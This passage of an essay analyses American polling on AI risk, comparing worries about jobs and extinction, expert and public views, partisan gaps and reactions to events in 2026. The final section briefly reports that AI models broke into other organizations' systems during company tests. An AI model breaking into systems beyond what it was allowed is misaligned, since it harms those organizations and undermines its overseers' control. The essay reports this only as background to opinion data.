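Probability alone doesn't justify putting jobs first, though. Suppose a worker sees a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years and a 30% chance that it will take their job. If their life is worth $10 million and the job $100,000, the expected loss is $200,000 from death and $30,000 from losing the job. The worker could still put jobs first if they think politicians can protect jobs but can't do anything about extinction.

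Some people seem to feel they can't do anything about AI. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everybody, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Voters may also doubt that their vote matters on this issue, since 49% trust neither party to handle AI.

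People asked to name the top issues have to choose among them, so someone can support AI safety rules without ranking AI above the cost of living. When the Associated Press and NORC had people rate each goal separately, about eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

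People also see AI as more dangerous for society than for themselves. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans called generative AI, which produces text and images, very or extremely risky for society, while only 23% called it that risky for themselves. Extinction would kill the respondents too, so many of those who called AI risky for society must have had other harms in mind.

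### Experts asked the same questions

The public is more worried than experts about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. In 2024 Pew asked the public and about 1,000 American AI experts the same questions, and found that 51% of the public was more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. Pew also found that 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs within 20 years. By June 2026 the share of the public expecting fewer jobs had reached 71%.

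The comparison is rougher for extinction because the questions differ. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Few people would call a 5% chance "likely", the word 27% of voters accepted, and it is very far from "almost certainly", which 17% chose in Politico's poll. These members of the public are more pessimistic than the typical researcher was in 2023. Both expert surveys predate the advances of 2026, and experts may have become more worried since.

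In a YouGov survey of 2,177 adults in February 2026, 43% of those who had ever worked in technology were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. But the technology group could include anyone from programmers to salespeople, so it is a poor substitute for a sample of AI researchers.

### How fast people expect AI to improve

If straight-line thinking keeps people calm about AGI, they should expect AI to improve steadily but underestimate how fast. YouGov's spring poll comes closest to testing this. Respondents compared AI with professionals at 15 tasks, drawn at random from 22, first at the time of the poll and then as they expected it to be in ten years. The table shows the share who rated AI better than the professionals.

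| Task | AI is better now | AI will be better in a decade |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Average of all 22 tasks | 19% | 23% |

These people expected hardly any change. Someone who extended the past ten years of progress in a straight line would expect much more, because AI in 2016 could do very little of the programming it can do now. Few people expected AI to improve but stay worse than people, as the share who rated it much worse than professional drivers fell only from 28% to 24%.

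The answers look more like first-guess error than linear extrapolation. People rated AI's present abilities just before answering the question about the future, and they could have anchored on those ratings. A pollster could test this by asking a random half of the sample only about the future. People may also have doubted that a machine could ever do some of the tasks well, such as judging court cases or writing stand-up comedy.

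Yet 54% in the same poll said that AI was already more intelligent than people or likely would be eventually. They may expect this after 2036, or they may not have connected the two questions. Other surveys suggest that the public expects dramatic advances soon. In the 2023 round of the AIMS survey, which the Sentience Institute runs to track attitudes toward AI, the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive in five years, though sentience is not the same as AGI.

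No published study seems to have measured people's exponential growth bias and compared it with their beliefs about AI. In the closest experiment, conducted in 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen groups of Americans that experts expected transformative AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The earlier dates did little to change people's views on job losses or what the government should do. This is some evidence against the idea that people would demand action if they knew how soon AGI might come, though they may not have believed the forecasts.

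The claim that the public is calm about AI because people misjudge exponential growth rests so far on studies of other subjects. Researchers could test it as Lammers and colleagues did for COVID-19, by teaching a random half of a sample how fast a measure of AI ability has been doubling and then asking everyone about AI timelines, danger and policy.

### Dread, novelty and personal use

The psychologist Paul Slovic offered a different account of why people fear some hazards more than others. In a 1987 article in *Science*, he described studies in which people rated hazards on many characteristics, and these mostly reduced to two factors. One is dread, which is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. The other is how unknown the hazard is, which depends on whether it is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. The public's sense of risk followed dread most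 closely, while experts' judgments followed the number of deaths expected each year. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power riskiest, and experts ranked it twentieth.

An AI that escapes human control would score high on both characteristics, and Slovic's account correctly predicts that the public would worry more than the experts. It is worse at explaining which dangers of AI people fear. Extinction is the most dreadful outcome, but people rate hacking and job losses as higher risks. A Quinnipiac University poll also found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own.

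People who use AI more tend to be less negative about it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to affect the United States negatively over ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. But people who dislike AI probably avoid it, which would produce this pattern even if using AI didn't reassure anyone. If it did, concern should have fallen as use spread. Chatbot use among American adults rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in early 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), but the public remained just as wary. Adults under 30 in Annenberg's survey used AI about as heavily as everyone else but were more negative about it.

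Different worries about AI also tend to go together. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people who expected AI to take jobs were more pessimistic about its other effects. One possible reason, from Slovic's later research, is that people judge a technology's risks partly by whether they like it. Someone who resents AI for its effect on jobs may then agree that it could end humanity without judging that risk separately.

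Films could make an AI disaster easier to imagine, as Theusch's remark suggests, but they don't adequately explain the recent rise in concern. *Terminator* came out in 1984, and Pew's figure rose mainly between 2021 and 2023 among people aged 30 and over.

### Distrust and politics

In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This fits the finding that people fear misuse of AI more than they fear machines acting alone, though they could also distrust the companies because they already fear AI.

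Distrust can also make people less worried, if they distrust those giving the warnings. Engagious (2026), which tests political messages, told respondents that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Respondents supported the proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

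Political differences over AI seem to be fairly new. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. But an October 2025 study by Clearer Thinking found no significant link between politics and overall concern about AI. Together, all the personal characteristics it considered explained only 8% of the differences in people's concern.

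Growth bias can't easily explain a gap that opened this way. Lammers and colleagues found that conservatives underestimated the growth of COVID-19 more than liberals did, and they may also underestimate the growth of AI more. But a lasting difference in how the two groups perceive growth should already have produced a gap in 2023. People more likely took cues from politicians and commentators they trust. Trump called warnings about AI a hoax in September 2026, and in October 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

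Some polls show little partisan divide. In Politico's poll, 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. A CBS News poll from the same week found that views of AI did not closely follow party or age.

### After the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. In September, an Anthropic researcher quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69% of Americans had followed the news about the slowdown (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

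Concern rose on some measures but not on others. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the September poll, a change that could be due to chance in a sample of 1,277. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a sharper increase in a September 18–21 poll. Quinnipiac found no increase in the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which was 55% in March and 53% in September.

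Quinnipiac's larger rise came before the incidents. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that in the year to March 2026, the share expecting more harm than good rose 11 points and the share expecting fewer jobs rose 14. Answers to a question about daily life also may not show the effect of a break-in at a distant company. The incidents and the experts' warnings came so close together that these polls can't separate their effects.

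Opinion has moved much faster on data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, than on AI itself. Annenberg surveyed largely the same people in February–March and June–July. The share expecting AI to harm the country fell only from 42% to 39%, but opposition to new data centers in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. Residents can see a data center and try to stop it at a local meeting, which they can't do with AGI.
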